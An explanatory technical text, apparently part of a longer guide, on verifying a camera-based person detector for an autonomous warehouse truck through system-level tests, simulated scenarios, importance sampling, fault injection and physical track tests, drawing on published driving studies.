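The gap between the two kinds of test is probably smaller for the truck than in the driving studies, but nobody seems to have measured it for such a machine. A steering network affects what its camera sees next many times a second, so its errors can build on one another. A person detector that only triggers a stop has much less influence on what the camera sees, but it still has some. For example, the truck might stop half a metre from a kneeling worker, who is now below the camera's view. If the software lets the truck restart when it detects nobody, the truck will drive into the worker.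 Images collected by someone walking around the warehouse with a camera would probably not include that view.

### The argument for system-level tests, premise by premise

The case for testing the whole system can be set out in four steps:

1. The training and test data leave gaps.
2. The harm that a component error does depends on the rest of the system.
3. Only tests of the whole system show that dependence.
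4. So assurance that the machine is safe needs such tests.

The premise that the data leave gaps is secure, for the reasons in the previous section. Closed-loop operation adds another gap, because recordings of good driving contain few of the situations that a machine's own errors create. But these gaps alone don't favour system-level tests, which leave far larger ones. Ul Haq's team spent 350 hours testing about 700 scenarios, and a computer could score millions of stored images in that time.

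The makers can use the dataset to cover a wide range of situations and reserve their few system tests for those where the hazard analysis expects the most harm. In the steering results, good dataset scores were a less reliable guide to system performance than bad ones. So if the detector does badly on stored images of kneeling people, the makers can retrain it without running any simulations, but if it does well, they still have to run the closed-loop tests.

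**Harm depends on the rest of the system.** The oily floor is a simple example. In a less obvious one, Gao and colleagues tested turns that a model normally completed, but rotated the car by 4 degrees just as it entered the junction. When the car was rotated towards the inside of the turn, one model failed 3 of 17 turns and another failed 5 of 27, but neither failed when it was rotated towards the outside. A third model failed 14 of 44 turns with the outside rotation and none with the inside rotation. Moving the car sideways by 5 centimetres caused one failure in 176 runs. An error of a given size could therefore be harmless or serious, depending on its direction and how the model recovered from it. The conventional parts matter too. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) notes that a plan can score well on recorded data and still be hard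 for the car's controller to follow.

The premise that only tests of the whole system show that dependence is too strong as it stands. Engineers used one formula above to work out, without testing a truck, that the detector may take up to 15 frames on a dry floor and 5 on an oily one. They could turn this into a requirement for the detector, such as "never miss a person for more than four frames in a row", and check it on stored video. This is a sensible way to work for a protective stop, where the chain from detection to braking is short.

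But the formula relies on assumptions about the brakes, the floor and the delay between camera and controller that somebody has to check on the complete truck. It also covers only the failures the engineers thought of, which did not include the restart beside the kneeling worker. There is no comparable formula for steering, and the search for rules to replace one got no further than 71%. The argument needs only the weaker premise that analysis can predict part of the dependence, but only tests of the whole system can check the prediction and reveal what it left out.

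**So assurance needs system-level tests.** This conclusion follows if we use the weaker premise, but it shows only that the tests are necessary, not that they are sufficient. Two practical objections concern how much an engineer can learn from these tests.

A system may pass a test by luck. In one of the simulators, Gao and colleagues ran each turn from eight slightly different starts. For most models, 23% to 41% of the turns had mixed results, with passes from some starts and failures from others. For one model, the figure was 69%. Ten metres before the junction, the researchers usually couldn't tell a drive that would fail from one that would succeed. If the truck would hit a kneeling worker from three of eight starting positions, a single test would still pass five times in eight. The truck's makers therefore have to repeat each test with small variations and report the share of passes.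 TR 5469 recommends this for a stopping function, with repeated runs on site and a statistical analysis of the results.

The other objection is that a failed test is hard to trace to its cause. If the truck hits a dummy, any of the six links between camera and brakes may have caused it. But engineers can replace one link at a time. In a simulator, they can give the truck the true positions of all the people instead of the detector's boxes. If it now stops in time, the detector was the problem. If it doesn't, they should check the later links. Gao and colleagues did much the same with 71 failed turns. They corrected each plan for the error in the car's heading before the controller received it, and 36 of the turns then succeeded. As a check, they applied corrections of the same size in random directions, and only 3 turns succeeded. Heading errors therefore explain about half of these failures.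 The cause of the other half is still unknown, so the objection still partly holds.

### More tests or a conventional safeguard

A more fundamental objection is that makers might do better to spend their money on a safeguard that doesn't rely on AI. Such a safeguard limits the harm from failures that nobody has found, while tests reduce risk only when they find a failure and somebody fixes it. TR 5469 also favors designing the system to tolerate failures over improving only the quality of the AI. Its options include a simple non-AI backup that takes over when a monitor detects a problem, and a supervisor that keeps the AI's commands within safe limits.

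*Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a safeguard can matter. It describes a driving model that came third in a 2026 competition. A layer of ordinary rules limits the car's speed according to the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead. The car failed 35 of 433 simulated scenes with this limit and 103 without it, using the same learned model. Failures from hitting the vehicle in front rose from 15 to 76 when the limit was removed. However, the safeguard is not fully independent, because the rules rely on the learned model to detect the vehicle ahead and supply its distance and speed. If the model misses that vehicle, the rules cannot limit the car's speed in response.

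The laser scanner in the redesigned truck from the previous section would be independent of the camera. Suppose the scanner monitors a 2-metre zone at full speed, and the camera slows the truck to 1 metre per second whenever it detects a person beyond that zone. At the lower speed the truck needs only 0.75 metres to stop, so the scanner could monitor a shorter zone. If the camera misses somebody, the truck stays at full speed and the scanner keeps its 2-metre zone, so the scanner stops the truck abruptly before it hits the person.

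The makers might let the camera overrule the scanner when it identifies the object as a box, to avoid stops for stray boxes. But the safety function would then depend on the detector again, and a crouching worker would again be in danger if the detector mistook them for a box.

The choice depends mostly on what the AI component is allowed to do. If it can only make the machine more cautious, a conventional safeguard is usually the better choice, and the detector's errors cause delays more than they reduce safety. If it can make the machine less cautious, the makers can't avoid the work of testing it. They need some system-level tests in either case, because a scanner that sweeps a flat plane near the floor won't detect an arm that reaches in above it, and the scanner and the AI detector may interact in ways that neither supplier foresaw.

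### What each level of testing is for

TR 5469 separates two kinds of testing, which fits this evidence. The detection of people is tested on a large database, whose size follows from the target failure rate, and the stopping function is tested repeatedly on site.

The database lets the makers find out which people the detector misses, and how often, across far more postures, clothes and lighting conditions than they could stage. It is also the quickest way to compare versions. Wang and colleagues cite work at the robotaxi company Waymo in which dataset error and closed-loop failures fell together in a regular way as one family of models grew, but the relationship did not hold between different designs. The makers can therefore use the score to decide whether a new version of the detector is worth putting on a truck, but they should trust it less after switching to a new type of network.

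Tests of the complete truck check whether the detector's remaining misses would hurt anyone, and whether the brakes, delays and restart logic behave as the calculations assumed. A bad result in either the database tests or the truck tests is reason enough to hold back a release, but a good database result only allows the detector to move on to the next round of tests, most of which will be run in a simulator.

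## Virtual testing: choosing and running simulated scenarios

In virtual testing, software simulates some or all of the machine and its surroundings. The truck's makers can use it to send a simulated worker into the truck's path thousands of times overnight, which they could never do with a real person. The hard part is choosing what to simulate. That choice determines whether the makers get an estimate of the failure rate or only a list of faults.

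### From a hazard to a verdict

A simulator cannot directly run a hazard analysis entry such as "truck hits a worker who steps out from behind a rack". *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) proposed three levels of detail for turning such an entry into a test, and researchers still use its terms.

A functional scenario describes the situation in words: a truck drives down an aisle, and a worker steps out from behind a rack into its path. A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and gives each one a range:

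- truck speed: 0.5 to 2 metres per second
- distance to the worker when they come into view: 1 to 6 metres
- walking speed of the worker: 0.5 to 2 metres per second
- deceleration that the floor allows: 1 to 2 metres per second squared
- light in the aisle: 50 to 500 lux

A concrete scenario fixes one value for each parameter, so a computer can run it and repeat it exactly. Menzel and colleagues want separate levels of scenario description because safety experts need to discuss hazards in ordinary language, while a simulator needs numbers.

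A concrete scenario becomes a test case once it has a pass criterion, according to *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020). For a self-parking car that meets a partly hidden pedestrian, *Simulation-based Safety Assurance for an AVP System incorporating Learning-Enabled Components* (2023) gives the criterion that the car must not collide with anyone unless it is already standing still. The exception makes sense for the truck too, since a worker may walk into a stopped truck.

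Suppose the worker comes into view 2.5 metres ahead of a truck travelling at full speed, then stands still. The truck passes the test on a dry floor, where it needs 2 metres to stop, but fails on an oily floor, where it needs 3 metres.

If the worker appears only 1.5 metres ahead, the truck fails even on a dry floor with a perfect detector. *OnCue* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that identifies such cases in road traffic. It takes a simulated encounter with a hidden pedestrian, cyclist or vehicle and tries up to 1,316 braking and steering manoeuvres from the moment the hazard comes into view. The encounter is "reactive" if at least one manoeuvre is safe, and "anticipatory" if none is but one would have been safe with an earlier view. The labels depend on which manoeuvres the program tries. For the truck, an anticipatory collision is a reason to lower the speed limit beside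 the racks, and retraining the detector would not help.

To decide whether a test passed, the makers also need a test oracle, which is a source of the correct result. For stored images, the oracle is the annotators' labels, which can contain mistakes. A simulator has the worker's exact position in every frame, so the makers can check automatically whether the truck touched the worker and whether the detector's box was in the right place. TR 5469 lists this accurate ground truth as an advantage of simulation.

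Testers still have to judge when the detector should have found a worker, for example if only an elbow is visible. Ma and colleagues count a hazard as visible when a line of sight from the sensor reaches any part of it in three consecutive frames. A different rule could make the same detector look faster or slower.

### Model-, software- and hardware-in-the-loop tests

The makers can include more or less of the real truck in the simulation. TR 5469 names three types of test without explaining them. For the truck, they would look like this:

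| Type | What runs | Faults it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Model-in-the-loop | Simplified models of the detector, the control logic and the brakes | Design errors, such as a stopping distance that is too short for an oily floor, or a restart beside a kneeling worker |
| Software-in-the-loop | The truck's real code, including the trained network, on an ordinary computer with rendered images | People the network misses, a confidence threshold that is too high, a mix-up of metres and centimetres |
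| Hardware-in-the-loop | The same code on the truck's own computer and safety controller, wired to the simulator | Late frames, an overloaded processor, a stop command that gets lost |

In a model-in-the-loop test, the detector may be a single formula that finds a person in 95% of frames. The test then runs very fast, but it cannot reveal that the real network misses people in dark clothing unless somebody has put that into the formula. A software-in-the-loop test can reveal this if the rendered clothing resembles real clothing. A hardware-in-the-loop test usually has to run in real time because the real controller needs its inputs at their normal pace, so a ten-second encounter takes ten seconds to test.

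TR 5469 advises running the same scenarios with all three types, which also helps to trace faults. If the truck stops in time when its code runs on an office computer but not on the truck's own hardware, the cause is probably timing or the hardware. How far these results can be trusted depends on the simulator's credibility, which the next section covers.

### Ways of choosing scenarios

Ten values for each of the five parameters give 100,000 concrete scenarios for one line of the hazard analysis. TR 5469 lists several ways to choose among them.

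In random sampling, a program might pick any value in each range with equal probability. In constrained sampling, the makers first exclude some values or combinations, such as a worker standing inside a rack. Both methods find faults, but neither gives a failure rate for the warehouse. If 3% of the random runs end in a collision, the rate in real encounters may differ, because the program chose oily floors as often as dry ones.

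Sampling from real usage solves this problem. The program draws each value as often as it occurs in the trucks' logs, so the share of runs that fail is an estimate of the failure rate in operation. Engineers call this plain Monte Carlo sampling. Its drawback is that nearly all real encounters are harmless, so nearly all the simulated ones are too.

The makers can instead run dangerous values more often than they occur. This finds faults sooner, and the makers can still estimate the failure rate if they correct for the higher frequency. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) discusses the same issue for road tests, where engineers can pick routes with many critical situations but need a similar correction to apply the results to ordinary driving.

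Finally, a search algorithm can use the result of each run to choose the next one, for example by moving towards scenarios in which the truck stopped closer to the worker. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) found 129% more failures with a focused search than with random tests, averaged over two driving systems. The gain was 187% for one system and 37% for the other. The results of a search can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because fifty collisions may all be small variations on one encounter that would happen once in a century.

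For estimating failure rates, *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) names plain Monte Carlo sampling and two faster alternatives, importance sampling and subset simulation.

### Importance sampling

Suppose the truck hits somebody in one encounter in a million, so the failure probability p is 10⁻⁶. The makers simulate N encounters sampled from real usage and divide the number of collisions by N. The expected number of collisions is Np, and chance typically moves the actual number up or down by about the square root of that. The relative error is therefore about

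√(Np) / Np = 1 / √(Np)

For a relative error of 10%, Np has to be 100, which requires N = 100 million runs. At ten seconds of computing per run, one computer would need about 32 years.

Importance sampling makes failures more common in the simulation and then gives each one less weight. Let P(x) be the probability of a scenario x in real usage and q(x) its probability in the simulation. Each failure counts as

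W(x) = P(x) / q(x)

of a failure, and the estimate is the sum of these weights divided by N. For example, suppose one real encounter in 1,000 happens on an oily floor, and the makers put oil on the floor in half of their runs. A collision on oil then has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. If they also make workers step out at close range in half the runs, when this really happens in one encounter in 100, that contributes a factor of 0.02. When the two conditions are independent, a collision that involves both has a weight of 0.002 × 0.02 = 0.00004.

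Suppose the makers change the sampling so that 1% of runs fail and every failure has the same weight. That weight must be 10⁻⁶/10⁻² = 10⁻⁴. In 10,000 runs they can expect 100 failures, give or take 10, so the relative error is again 10%. The estimate is 100 × 10⁻⁴ / 10,000 = 10⁻⁶, the correct value. The computing time falls from 32 years to 28 hours.

Equal weights are the ideal case. If one failure in 100 has 100 times the weight of each of the others, the makers need about 250,000 runs for the same precision, because a few heavily weighted failures dominate the result.

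The more serious danger is a tilt that misses a way of failing. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) state in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* that for an estimate to be right on average, q(x) must be above zero for every scenario that can occur and can lead to a crash. Suppose oily floors cause 60% of the truck's collisions and kneeling workers cause 40%. If the simulation never includes a kneeling worker, the estimate settles at 0.6 in a million, and more runs will narrow the error margin around this wrong value.

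A tilt that makes kneeling workers rarer without excluding them satisfies the condition, but it isn't much better in practice. Suppose collisions with them occur 0.2 times per million simulated runs, half as often as in reality, so each has a weight of 2. The chance of seeing even one in 10,000 runs is 0.2%, so the makers will almost certainly get the low estimate. If one appears, it adds 2/10,000 to the estimate, which is 200 times the true failure rate. A common precaution is to draw some of the runs, say a tenth, from real usage. No weight can then exceed 10, but collisions that are rare in real usage may still fail to appear.

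The correction also depends on accurate estimates of how often each condition occurs in real use. If there is oil on the floor in one encounter in 200, but the estimate from the logs is one in 1,000, every collision on oil gets a fifth of the weight it should have.

Subset simulation instead splits the rare event into steps. The makers might find that the truck stops within a metre of the worker in one encounter in ten, then run variations of those encounters and find that one in ten of them ends within half a metre, and so on. Six such steps reach a probability of one in a million, since 0.1⁶ = 10⁻⁶. This method too can miss failures that don't begin with a close approach, such as when a frozen camera image turns a comfortable stop directly into a collision.

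### Accelerated testing of driving systems

Choosing a good tilt by hand is difficult when dozens of vehicles interact for minutes, so Feng and colleagues trained a neural network to choose it. Simulated traffic surrounded the car under test and mostly drove as people do in recorded data. At each moment, the network set the probability that the most threatening vehicle would make a dangerous move. The network was trained by reinforcement learning, in which it tried many choices and received a reward for those that made the final estimate more precise. Because crashes are rare, nearly all of the training data contained no useful information. The researchers therefore discarded the time steps in which the traffic could hardly affect the risk, which made up more than 99% of the total.

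On a simulated two-lane highway, reaching a set precision took 190 million tests with plain sampling and an average of 91,000 with the trained traffic, about 2,100 times fewer. The corrected crash rates agreed with those from 234 million plain tests, which is strong evidence that the method works, at least for a simulated driver simple enough to test that many times. Crashes were about 20,000 times as common in the trained traffic as in normal traffic, so the number of tests would have fallen about 20,000-fold if the weights had been equal, roughly ten times the reduction achieved with unequal weights. The comparison also leaves out the training, which ran on 500 processor cores.

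A tilt can make the estimated crash rate too low. This happened with an alternative training method in which the network learned only from traffic that it controlled itself. It could not learn about dangerous manoeuvres that it never produced. Collecting the training data with a separate, fixed policy solved the problem.

They then drove a real car on two test tracks among virtual vehicles. They needed 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, compared with more than 20 million by plain sampling. The tests used simplified models of human drivers, so the crash rates don't apply to real traffic.

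Members of the same group have since proposed independent safety tests based on this approach. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which combines predefined scenarios with long drives in accelerated traffic. *Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. About 3,500 simulated laps, which took 936 hours, gave an estimate of one crash per 330 miles, compared with about one per 330,000 miles for human drivers.

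However, the driving software received the true positions of all other road users, so the estimate covers only decisions made with perfect perception. Simulating the warehouse truck this way would leave out the person detector, the component that most needs testing. The simulated human drivers crashed almost exactly as often as real drivers in Michigan, but this is weaker evidence of realism than it seems, because the method adjusts the simulated drivers' errors to match crash statistics.

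The predefined scenarios showed where Autoware was weak, though they gave no crash rate. It failed 8 of the 14 scenario types. It hit pedestrians in 79% of cases when they crossed away from a marked crossing, but never when they used one. This is a reason to test the truck separately with workers at marked crossings and with workers elsewhere in the aisle.

Part I also derives a level of confidence from passed scenarios, assuming that a car that passes one test will probably pass very similar ones. One of the faults in Part II casts doubt on that assumption. In a small roundabout, Autoware changed its path to avoid another car and then got stuck, but only when the two cars were in a particular relative position. A few scenarios on either side of that position would have passed. The fault appeared during the long drives, and Autoware's developers fixed it.

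Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. A car cut in ahead of the truck, and the researchers added errors to the car's perceived position. In 2,000 runs with random errors, the truck never hit the car. A simple driver model from academic research crashed in 40% of runs in the same kind of test, so results from such models may be a poor guide to how easy it is to find faults in commercial systems.

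The researchers then trained two search methods on 1,000 runs each. The first used reinforcement learning to find errors that caused a collision. Of its next 300 runs, 95% ended in a collision, but the collisions tended to follow a single pattern. The second repeatedly trained a generator on the most dangerous runs so far. It produced only nine collisions in 300 runs, but these were more varied and involved errors that were much more probable. In four of the nine, the truck could not physically have braked in time. The makers of the warehouse truck would learn more from five different avoidable collisions than from hundreds that follow the same pattern.

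*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) proposes measuring this variety by how much of the full range of true failures the generated failures cover. This requires knowing the true range, which plain sampling can provide only for a system that fails fairly often.

### Learned generators and language models

Recordings of real traffic contain very few dangerous encounters with hidden road users. From 33,648 recorded drives, Ma and colleagues could replay only three suitable conflicts with a vehicle. Their learned generator, which inserts a hidden road user into a recording, produced 13,572. Testers can specify when the hazard comes into view and when it would hit the car. For each type of road user, more than 90% of the valid encounters matched both times to within 0.2 seconds. A test with a worker hidden behind a rack needs almost exactly this kind of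 control.

Testing more than one reaction time showed that extra time helped one planner and hurt another. With more time to react, PDM-Closed, which compares several possible paths, hit cyclists in 5.5% of encounters, down from 59.1%. LatentDriver, which learned its behaviour from data, did worse. The researchers also trained LatentDriver on safe manoeuvres from the generated encounters. Its collision rate in the reactive tests fell by 55 percentage points, but it also drove more slowly when there was no hazard, covering 12.7 metres less on average. The truck's makers should expect a similar trade-off between missed workers and needless delays.

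Language models can write scenarios from a description of the machine and its surroundings. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, ran two fairly small models on a laptop. One wrote room layouts for a simulated robot that had to visit numbered tiles without hitting obstacles, and the other criticized the layouts. If the robot did badly in a layout, the first model wrote similar ones; otherwise it wrote something new. The researchers tested each layout 50 times, using 512 layouts from the language models and 512 from each of two random generators.

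The robot completed about 80% of its runs in the random layouts and fewer in those from the language models. In the worst layout, which had a dense cluster of obstacles near the start, it had 89 collisions in 50 runs. But most of the language models' layouts were not especially hard, and the robot's typical scores were higher in them than in the random layouts. Its lower completion rate came from a larger number of very bad results. The robot had trained on randomly generated rooms, which probably favoured it in the random tests.

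Language models also break rules. When Hodge and colleagues removed part of the instructions, the model made obstacles larger than the permitted maximum or put them on the robot's starting point. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) recommend that, where a correct answer can be formally defined, such models be used as assistants whose output other tools check. A program can easily check that a simulated worker isn't inside a rack, but checking whether the scenario is realistic is much harder. A language model also doesn't supply the probability that its scenario will occur, so its scenarios can reveal faults but cannot give a failure rate unless the makers estimate those probabilities from other data.

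### Fault injection

Simulated scenarios can also cover problems that start in the machine rather than with the worker. In fault injection, testers deliberately break part of the machine to see whether the rest can handle the failure. They can do this on real hardware, but TR 5469 points out that a simulator lets them insert faults in more places and in combinations they could not produce in a real test.

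The makers can simulate a fault in each of the six links between the truck's camera and its brakes. They can smear the lens, freeze the image, delete the detector's boxes, add a metre to the estimated distance, delay the stop command or weaken the brakes. This gives six single faults and 15 pairs. Timing also matters. A half-second freeze has no effect in an empty aisle, but if it starts just as the worker steps out, the truck needs 3 metres to stop instead of 2. In a simulator, the makers can start the freeze at that moment and then at every tenth of a second before and after it. They can also check whether the truck detects that the image is out of date and stops for that reason.

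Hardware faults can also corrupt the network itself, for instance when a stray particle flips a bit in memory. Testers imitate this by changing individual weights, the learned numbers inside the network. TR 5469 cites research in which neural networks were fairly insensitive to such errors, and suggests using these tests to find the vulnerable parts.

The results apply only when the fault has occurred, so the makers also need to know how often it occurs. Suppose the truck hits the worker in 20% of runs with a frozen image. If the image freezes at the critical moment in one encounter in 100,000, this fault contributes two collisions per million encounters, twice the total in the earlier example.

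### Whether covering the parameters covers the world

The main objection to virtual testing is that a simulator contains only what somebody put into it. As with data coverage, the makers could run every combination on their list and still miss the kneeling worker, because the five parameters don't include posture. *Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle* (2025), one of the few studies set in a warehouse, organizes its checks with a grid of situations for a vehicle that may meet workers and other vehicles, but a situation missing from the grid would still go untested.

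Even the most advanced tests give results only for the conditions they simulate. Feng and colleagues cite a scheme that sorts the contents of a driving scenario into six layers, from the shape of the road to the weather and digital information. They varied two layers, the shape of the road and the moving objects. Their estimates are correct for that simulated world but provide no information about other conditions, such as fog.

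One reply is that long simulations can produce events that nobody planned. *TeraSim* (2025), which describes the traffic simulator used in the Autoware tests, argues that continuous traffic can produce sequences of improbable events and so reveal faults specific to each system. The roundabout fault supports this. But another fault that the researchers present as a discovery, that Autoware ignored traffic lights when predicting other cars' movements, was already in its manual. Such a simulator can also only produce new combinations of the vehicles and manoeuvres it already contains.

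Language models might help with this by suggesting entries for the hazard analysis that the engineers didn't think of, including ordinary events such as a worker kneeling to pick up a label. But Hodge and colleagues let their model vary only obstacles, tiles and the robot's starting position, so their results don't show how well this would work.

A more modest reply is to accept the limit and include it in the calculation. The earlier Good–Turing example gave a 0.5% chance that the next encounter would be of an unseen kind. Suppose the simulated failure rate for known kinds is one in a million, and the truck hits somebody in one of every 1,000 encounters of an unknown kind. The unknown kinds then contribute 0.005 × 0.001, or five collisions per million encounters, five times as many as all the known kinds in the simulator. The figure of one in 1,000 is a guess, and simulation cannot measure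 it. But the calculation suggests that the makers would now gain little from another 100 million runs of the same scenarios, and more from finding out what the scenarios lack. TR 5469 relies on physical tests and reported incidents to find what is missing.

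## Physical testing, and whether simulated results hold on hardware

In a physical test, engineers run the real machine, or real parts of it, on a bench, a track, a work site or the road. These tests can reveal effects missing from the simulator, and they show how far the truck's makers can trust the simulated results. But a track crew may manage only 25 runs in a day, so the makers have to choose carefully which tests to run.

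### What only hardware shows

The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 gives two examples of effects that are hard to reproduce in a simulator: the effect of hardware delays on feedback loops, and cascade effects, in which one event sets off another.

The simplest case is a delay in the truck's protective stop. Suppose the simulator passes each image to the detector at once, but the real camera and its cable take a tenth of a second. At full speed the truck travels 20 centimetres in that time, so every real stop is that much longer than the simulated one. A delay can do more harm in a feedback loop, where a machine keeps correcting its own movement. A steering system that responds to where the truck was a tenth of a second ago may turn too far, then too far back. *Mind the Gap!* reports similar behaviour in a small self-driving car, which took a less smooth path than its simulated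 copy, with sharper angles and more steering corrections. The researchers suspect the delay between the network's output and the car's mechanical response, though noisier images may also have contributed.

In a cascade, the truck might brake hard, the pallet might slide forward on the forks, and the jolt might bend the camera bracket, so that every later image is tilted. Engineers could simulate each of these steps, but only if somebody had thought of them first. The small car drove worse when its battery fell below 11.8 volts, from a maximum of 12.7, so the researchers had to keep recharging it. A simulation would also miss this effect unless somebody had modeled the battery.

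Wear and dirt are easier to anticipate but hard to quantify. The simulated forklift in *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026) has 21 connected bodies, tyres that slip, brakes that stick and hydraulic cylinders that leak, and the simulator recalculates them every half millisecond. Even a model this detailed can't predict where a particular truck will stop until somebody measures its worn brake pads and the actual floor. Similarly, the makers can draw a grey smear over a simulated image to represent a dirty lens, but a real film of grease and cardboard dust may scatter the light from a dock door quite differently.

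### Kinds of physical test

The truck's makers could test the stopping function in six settings, with more of the real world in each:

| Test | What is real | What it can show | Cost and risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bench | Single parts, such as the camera or the brakes | How much dirt the detector tolerates, how worn pads perform | Low cost, and nobody is near a moving truck |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | The moving truck, but not its camera images | Real delays and braking in response to a virtual worker | An empty hall and a system that tracks the truck |
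| Mixed reality | The truck and its camera images, except for a virtual worker | The same, with real light, floors and racks | Also software that merges the images without delay |
| Track | The truck and a dummy | Whether the truck stops before it reaches a solid object | Slow to set up, and a failure can damage the equipment |
| On-site | The truck and a dummy in the customer's hall | Problems with this floor, these lamps and these racks | The hall has to close |
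| Supervised field test | Normal operation, with somebody ready to stop the truck | Situations that nobody staged | Workers are exposed to failures that nobody has found yet |

In a vehicle-in-the-loop test, the tracking system sends the truck's position to the simulator, which renders what the camera would see from there. The detector processes the rendered image, and the real brakes respond. Names for these tests vary. For example, *Mind the Gap!* uses "hardware-in-the-loop" for a physical car on a physical track, with no simulator. A test report is therefore clearer if it lists which parts were real.

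*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) gives a rare account of how much labor track tests take. About eight people needed half a day to set up one scenario with a car and a pedestrian dummy, and another half day for around 25 runs. If all eight stayed for the whole day, each run took about two and a half person-hours, including setup. Because the setup took as long as all the runs, the makers of the truck would do well to run many variations of one scenario before they move the equipment.

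Unlike the other tests, supervised field tests expose people to the failures that the makers are looking for, and a supervisor may not be quick enough to help. Suppose the supervisor needs one second to notice that the truck isn't stopping and press a button. At 2 metres per second, the truck travels 2 metres in that second and another metre while it brakes. At 0.5 metres per second, it travels about 56 centimetres in total. The makers should start at low speed, or use a conventional laser scanner to trigger the protective stop and only record what the camera-based system would have done.

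*Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), which covers software testing in robotics, says that simulation is commonly used during development and real-world tests for validation. For the truck, the makers would measure the brakes and the camera on a bench, then drive the truck at virtual workers and later at a dummy. They would repeat the stop many times in the customer's hall, as TR 5469 recommends, with the heaviest permitted load and on the most slippery floor within the operational design domain. People would work around the truck only after these tests.

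### The reality gap and its two errors

The reality gap is the difference between how a test runs in simulation and how it runs in reality. The gap matters when it changes the verdict, which a difference of a few centimetres often doesn't. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways the verdict can change. False confidence means that the system passes in simulation but fails in reality, and a false alarm is the reverse.

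If the simulated floor has too much grip, the simulated truck stops in front of a worker the real truck would hit. If the simulated lamps are too dim, the detector misses people it would find in the real hall, and engineers may spend weeks retraining it to fix a problem that doesn't exist. The first error, false confidence, is usually worse because somebody may be hurt. The makers can reduce it by adding, say, 20 centimetres to every simulated stopping distance, but the truck will then fail more simulated tests that it would pass in reality. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore want researchers to report how often each error occurs.

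*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) describes the gap between simulation and reality as many small gaps, since every mechanism in a simulator is an approximation. *Physical AI* (2026) sorts these gaps by the symptoms they cause. If a machine carries out a correct plan at the wrong place or time, its simulated sensors probably differ from the real ones, and engineers should compare simulated and real recordings of matching situations and measure the total delay. If the simulator passes a run that would fail in reality, the pass criterion is wrong. For example, a simulated truck might pass because its chassis never touched a worker, even though the pallet sticking out from its forks did. *Physical AI* also warns that closed-loop operation amplifies any kind of gap.

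The October 2026 survey by Lambertenghi and colleagues covers 235 peer-reviewed studies that measure or reduce the reality gap in tests of automated driving, but few of them measure what a safety engineer needs. Of the 235 studies, 132 compared simulated and real results directly, mostly by looking at images, detections, speeds or paths. Only 34 studies reported safety outcomes such as collisions, and only 8 reported how often a system passed or failed, or how often a human had to take over. Ninety-one studies reported no hardware. Among the 179 studies that tried to narrow the gap, two modelled the timing of the vehicle's computer, where a delay could add 20 centimetres to the truck's stopping distance.

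Improving one of the popular measures might not make a test more trustworthy. For example, a more realistic image may not change how the car behaves. A small timing error, however, may turn a pass into a failure if the car was barely stopping in time. The survey omits industrial reports, so car companies may know more about this than appears in the published studies. Most of the public evidence about pass/fail verdicts comes from small experiments, and the three described next used one full-size car and two model cars.

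### Simulated failures on a real track

Fremont and colleagues tested whether failures found in simulation also occur with a real car. They used a 2018 Lincoln running Apollo 3.5, open-source driving software from January 2019, so the results are no longer good evidence of how well such software drives. But their comparison between simulator and track is still one of the clearest available.

In the scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates and walks on. A program varied three values: when the pedestrian started, how far they walked before hesitating, and how long they hesitated. The researchers counted a run as unsafe if the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of the car's centre. The front bumper is 2.1 metres from the centre, so a pedestrian directly in front of the car at that limit would be 0.4 metres from the bumper. About 2% of the 1,294 simulated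 runs were unsafe.

The researchers repeated seven of the simulated tests on a track, using a dummy on a motorized platform. They called a test marginal if it was safe in simulation but similar tests were unsafe.

| Verdict in simulation | Tests | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5, including one collision |
| Marginal | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The simulator was thus good at finding dangerous tests. The evidence that the tests it rated safe were safe is weaker, because it comes from only five runs. A car that failed one such run in four would still pass all five about 24% of the time.

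The unsafe marginal run is a case of false confidence. The car stayed 5.85 metres from the pedestrian in simulation, but came within 1.94 metres in one of three runs on the track. In the other two, it stayed 5.73 and 6.36 metres away. The simulated distance did not suggest a risk, since it was larger than the 5.45 metres in one of the tests rated safe, but the failure of similar tests did. For the truck, this is a reason to choose track tests from the edges of the regions where simulated failures cluster, even if the simulated truck stopped comfortably in those tests.

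Part of the difference came from the track tests, because the platform couldn't start automatically at the right moment and somebody had to start it by hand when a countdown ended. In one test, the smallest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five track runs. To remove this effect, Fremont and colleagues simulated four track runs five times each, using the actual timings. The simulated paths still differed from the real ones by about a metre on average, compared with 0.2 to 0.4 metres between repeated simulations. The largest deviations were 5 to 11 metres or seconds, on a measure that combines errors in place and time. The simulated car turned more sharply, perhaps because the simulator did not fully account for a slight uphill slope. The researchers concluded that simulation alone could not yet guarantee anything about the real car.

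The researchers also looked for the cause of each of the six unsafe runs. In the collision, the software had failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In another run, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the other four, it kept switching between giving way and going first. A test of the detector alone could have revealed only the missed detection.

### Simulated passes on a real model car

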